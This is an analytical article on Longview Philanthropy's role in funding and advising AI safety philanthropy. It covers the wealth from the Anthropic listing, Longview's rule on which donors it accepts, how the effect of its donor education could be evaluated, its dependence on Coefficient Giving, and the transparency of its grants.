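Anthropic's stock market listing could put far more money into the field. The co-founders' $112 billion pledge is about three times Transformer's March estimate. Anthropic also plans to put 5 per cent of its shares, or about $75 billion at the listing valuation, into a public benefit fund. Shareholders still had to approve this in October (Gamboa, 2026, *Anthropic expands AI support for nonprofits as it files to sell shares*). Roughly half of Anthropic's employees take part in its donation-matching scheme (Olson, 2026, *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*).

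Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI go public, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). Much of this would go to causes other than AI safety, but even 1 per cent would be $400 million a year, more than twice Longview's 2023 ceiling for all philanthropic spending on AI safety.

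Many of these donors already accept that AI is dangerous, and can reasonably ask why AI safety needs their money more than other causes. Charities for global health and animal welfare want it too, and Pollard quotes the philosopher Peter Singer calling this a "once-in-a-lifetime" chance to reduce extreme poverty. In 2023 Longview could have replied that hardly anyone was funding AI safety. By May 2026, according to lukeprog, dozens of philanthropists hoped to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years. Most of that money could not be spent until someone found and checked projects.

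If good advice is now scarcer than money, an extra million dollars does less good than it used to, and an adviser who can find good projects does more. Coefficient and Longview both supply advice, so this conclusion favours them. Another commenter, Marcus Abramovitch, doubted the premise. He estimated there were about 28 full-time AI safety workers for every full-time grantmaker, fewer than he thought a grantmaker could handle, and suggested that some grantmakers should do safety work themselves. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that the slowest part of the job was creating organisations that did not yet exist. If Alexander is right about his five organisations, though, ordinary donations can still do a lot of good.

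The argument about donor diversity holds up better, but it now favours different donors. A gift from an Anthropic engineer reduces a group's dependence on Coefficient but ties it more closely to the industry it may need to criticise. METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it refuses money from AI companies and their executives. The Tarbell Center, which publishes Transformer and has received money from Longview, also turns down gifts from the companies' employees. Donors whose wealth comes from outside AI are now more valuable to groups like these.

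Longview has said little in public about how the new wealth affects its case for giving, but it has set a rule about whose money it will take. Longview states on its About page, in a copy from 30 November 2026, that it accepts no donations from frontier AI companies, their founders or board members, or foundations they control. Donors also cannot direct its grant evaluations or its choice of focus areas. The statement is missing from a 24 November copy of the page, so Longview probably added it within two weeks of Anthropic's listing on 19 November. It may have followed the rule before publishing it.

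This rule bars Longview's funds from taking any of the co-founders' $112 billion. It is less clear whether Longview would advise a founder who gave directly to charities. The rule also does not cover ordinary employees, although Longview expects many of its new major donors to come from the industry. An early employee with $50 million in Anthropic shares has the same kind of interest in the company's success as a founder, though a smaller one.

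Donors from outside the industry also offer some protection against a crash. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose around 80 per cent of their value within two years, and suspected that even the field's established funders were heavily exposed to AI. Such a fall would cut the co-founders' pledge to about $22 billion. Someone Chen consulted suggested that this might be fine, because funding would be worth much less then. That is plausible if the crash comes because AI progress has stalled. But Anthropic could also lose most of its value because the government shut it down in favour of a rival. Much of the money would then disappear while the risks remained.

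## Does the teaching work, and can outsiders tell?

Longview Philanthropy wrote in a spring 2026 job notice, *Business Operations Analyst/Associate*, that it had directed about $100 million between 2018 and 2024 and advised on more than $70 million in 2025. It aimed for about $200 million in 2026, more than in all its earlier years combined, and expected to become the second-largest grantmaker in AI safety.

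These totals cover nuclear weapons and other causes too, and Longview gives no separate total for AI. In a mid-2025 notice, *AI Grantmaker (Generalist or US AI Policy)*, Longview said it expected to direct "tens of millions of dollars" to reducing AI risks that year. It also counted more than $120 million that it had "directly influenced or moved" since its founding. That phrase could cover anything from a grant Longview chose itself to a gift that a donor had already planned and asked Longview to check.

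Longview Philanthropy says the Frontier AI Fund raised $20 million between December 2024 and September 2025 and paid out $11.1 million to 18 organisations, an average of about $617,000 each. The fund had raised about $9 million by the time of the mid-2025 notice, so more than half the money arrived in the last few months, and one or two large gifts could account for that.

Longview Philanthropy is closing its public Emerging Challenges Fund. It announced in *Emerging Challenges Fund* that the fund had stopped taking new donations, because running a public fund well takes a lot of time and Longview is better suited to advising major donors. The fund had granted more than $3.5 million since August 2022. Longview now directs smaller donors to a fund run by Giving What We Can, a charity that promotes effective giving, though it says it has not evaluated that fund in depth.

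Three donors signed the Giving Pledge after Longview introduced them. This is the closest thing to a result of donor education, because signing is a decision about how to give. But signatories can give to any charitable cause, and Longview does not say how many other donors it introduced or whether these three were already thinking of signing.

### What donors would have done anyway

A donor who gives $1 million after a series of seminars may have decided to give it before the first one. This is especially likely for AI, because many of Longview's AI donors already take the risks seriously when they first come to Longview. Longview worked with more such donors in 2025, and they account for part of its growth that year. lukeprog also described philanthropists who were waiting for someone to find and check projects, and they too need advice more than persuasion.

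The totals also leave out failures, such as someone who attends a summit, finds the argument weak and gives nothing, or someone who might have given later but was put off by a bad session.

Suppose, using invented numbers, the people Longview taught give $50 million to AI safety in a year, and teaching them cost $4 million. The value of the teaching depends on how much of the $50 million they would have given to AI safety anyway.

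| Share they would have given anyway | Money the teaching added | Added per dollar spent on teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $40 million | $10.00 |
| 50% | $25 million | $6.25 |
| 90% | $5 million | $1.25 |
| 95% | $2.5 million | $0.63 |

An outsider who knew the $50 million figure exactly would still not know whether the teaching was worth its cost. The estimate is also most sensitive to error when the share is high. Raising the share from 90 to 95 per cent halves the benefit, and interviews with a few dozen donors would hardly be enough to distinguish the two.

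Longview may also help donors who would have given anyway to give more effectively. In the 90 per cent case, if Longview helped the other $45 million do a fifth more good, that would be worth another $9 million, nearly twice what the persuasion added. Most of the credit would go to the grant recommendations, though donors who have learned about the field may also judge them better.

Longview could learn more about whether its teaching works than it has published. It could ask donors before their first session how much they plan to give and to what, then compare the answers with their actual giving over the next two years. Researchers have already surveyed an audience at Harvard before and after a public event on AI risk, and surveying attendees at a summit would be no harder. Longview could run a better test by inviting some interested donors immediately and others a year later, but it has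 so few major donors that one billionaire's giving could dominate the result.

Longview probably already has some of the data needed to judge whether its teaching works. In 2025 it advertised for account managers who would keep dashboards on donors' engagement and how close each donor was to giving. These records would show who gave after which meeting, but not who would have given without it. Outsiders have only the totals and a few testimonials that Longview picked.

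### The nearest thing to an outside evaluation

No outsider appears to have evaluated the teaching. Giving What We Can has looked at Longview as a grantmaker, but says it has not evaluated the organization "in any other capacity".

Townsend (2023) carried out that review in *Evaluation report — Longview’s Emerging Challenges Fund* and recommended the fund. Giving What We Can planned to give it half the budget of its own catastrophic-risk fund. Townsend found that Longview's network of experts was larger than he had expected, and he could follow the reasoning behind the grants he examined. In one older case, he checked Longview's forecasts against public information and found that the grantee had done at least as well as predicted.

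Townsend acknowledged the limits of this work. Giving What We Can had started the fund, asked Longview to run it and written its public reports, and both organisations then belonged to the same legal entity. The researchers had about ten working days for each organisation they reviewed, including planning and discussion. They saw some or all of the reasoning behind six grants or investigations from outside the fund. They saw only one case in which a grant went unfunded after Longview had considered it thoroughly, which is too few to show how demanding Longview was.

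Townsend also noted in the review that the fund often supported projects that another funder would otherwise have paid for. So even if a seminar persuades someone to give, the gift may only free another funder's money for its next-best project.

The fund is closing, the Frontier AI Fund did not exist in 2023, and Longview has hired most of its AI grantmakers since then. The review is decent evidence that Longview investigated grants carefully three years ago, but it provides almost no evidence about whether Longview's seminars change what donors do.

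### Who pays for free advice

Longview doesn't charge its clients, so someone else has to pay for the teaching. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) listed ten grants to Longview totaling about $22.3 million. About $20 million of this was for running costs, including one grant of $15,961,273 in October 2024.

Open Philanthropy's *Longview Philanthropy Effective Giving Information Sharing* records a smaller grant of $595,426 specifically for free research and teaching on effective giving, aimed at the public as well as philanthropists. The large grant supports an organisation that combines education, advice and grantmaking, so outsiders cannot work out what the teaching costs either.

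One advantage of free advice is that Longview can tell a donor that a favourite project is weak without risking fees. According to Longview, many of its senior staff have also pledged to give at least a tenth of their income to the kinds of projects they recommend, which gives them a reason to care about the projects' quality. But an adviser who charges fees loses income when clients leave over bad advice, whereas Longview's running costs are covered for as long as its backers are satisfied, even if its clients leave.

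Longview told applicants in 2025 that everything it offers is independent and often reviewed by outside experts. Its newer rule goes further by barring donors from directing or approving its grant evaluations. Coefficient would not need to interfere, though. According to Open Philanthropy's *Longview Philanthropy — General Support*, it pays Longview's costs as part of its work to expand "the community of people focused on global catastrophic risk reduction". If Longview's seminars began sending donors towards malaria nets, Coefficient's grants would no longer serve that purpose.

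The same funding is also weak evidence that the work is going well. Coefficient gave about $4 million for running costs in a grant dated December 2023 and four times as much in October 2024, though the two grants may cover different periods. It probably saw information about donors that outsiders cannot. But it wanted donors to reach Longview's conclusions, so its approval is weaker evidence than a sceptic's would be.

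Wang (2026) is suspicious of such ties in general and alleges, in the Stanford Review article *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, that effective altruists planned a campaign for a government-imposed slowdown of AI. The link to Longview is Page Hedley, a director there from 2024 to 2025, who later helped lead Guidelight AI Standards. Guidelight gave organisational support to a July 2026 open letter in which 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the government to slow automated AI development.

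Wang also writes that Longview received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund, the charitable fund of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange collapsed in November 2022. The source is an archived copy of the fund's website, which may show what the fund awarded rather than what it paid.

None of this shows that Longview had any part in the letter. People in every field take what they have learned to new jobs, and Wang offers no evidence about what Longview tells donors. The article does support the narrower claim that the people who fund, advise and campaign on AI safety often come from the same circle.

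### Do donors hear only one side?

In the academic book chapter *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff examine that circle more carefully. They trace the field to transhumanism (a movement that welcomes a "post-human" future), an online community devoted to better reasoning, and effective altruism. They describe close relationships with major donors and report other scholars' complaint that AI safety is a "near-monoculture". They write about the whole field rather than Longview, but Longview draws many of its experts and ideas from that field.

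Campos and Schiff also point out that some of the feared harms may appear only in the future, so funders get little feedback on which strategies work. This makes a shared outlook more dangerous. Doctors who all believe in the same useless drug can eventually see that patients are not recovering, but donors who back a mistaken plan for preventing an AI catastrophe may never find out, because they could take the absence of a catastrophe as a sign that the plan worked.

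Longview says donors can check its reasoning. Longview Philanthropy's *Grantmaking* promises a written report with every recommendation, covering the main evidence, the best case against the grant, the remaining uncertainties, numerical predictions and a plan for following up. Longview recommends a grant only if at least two staff members consider it exceptional. Donors can also question the experts they meet, and those giving millions can afford to hire someone to challenge Longview's reasoning.

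This is a good answer for individual grants. A donor can hand someone who disagrees a written argument with numbers in it, which is much harder to do with a talk over dinner. But Townsend found that the documents Longview sent to donors generally contained fewer considerations than its staff had discussed internally. Longview may have changed this since 2023.

The answer is weaker for the choice of cause. A donor can read every objection to a project for tracking AI chips without hearing from anyone who thinks the money would be better spent on fixing biased or unreliable AI already in use, or that extinction is too speculative to plan for. Longview could invite a serious critic to each summit, and may already do so, but outsiders cannot tell.

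### What stays private

The public page on the Frontier AI Fund lists the kinds of work it pays for but does not name the 18 organisations. Longview sends the fund's first report to people considering giving more than $100,000. Everyone else has to rely on grantees that choose to disclose their grants.

Longview says privacy lets it back confidential or riskier projects, which is a convincing reason for some grants. A team working to prevent the theft of AI models may not want to advertise its plans, and a founder may be more willing to try something difficult if failure won't be public. The reason is less convincing for advocacy, which the fund also supports, because the public has an interest in knowing who funds efforts to change the law. Privacy also hides poor grants from outsiders.

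The closure of the Emerging Challenges Fund will make this worse, because its annual reports let anyone see what Longview supported and why. Townsend found that the early reports left out the case against each grant, though Longview's staff had usually considered it. Townsend put much of the blame on Giving What We Can, which wrote those reports. Longview plans to publish a final report in 2026.

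Longview could be more open without naming any grantee. It attaches numerical predictions to its recommendations, so it could publish how often the outcomes it called 70 per cent likely happened. But it may not have those figures, because in 2023 forecasts were an optional part of its investigations, and it told Townsend that it checked them only when renewing a grant.

One reader, Zach Stein-Perlman, gave the private funds a mixed endorsement in the comments on Longview Philanthropy's November 2025 post, but this is weak evidence about their results. He was predicting that the Frontier AI Fund would make good grants, not judging its record. His doubts about the Digital Sentience Fund were tentative, and he later added that he knew of no great opportunities its manager was missing.

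The manager replied within 15 hours and included a rough breakdown of the fund's recent grants and related donations. About half the money had gone to bringing people into the field, 40 per cent to research, and a little over 10 per cent to work aimed at AI companies. Longview's public page on the Frontier AI Fund has no such breakdown.
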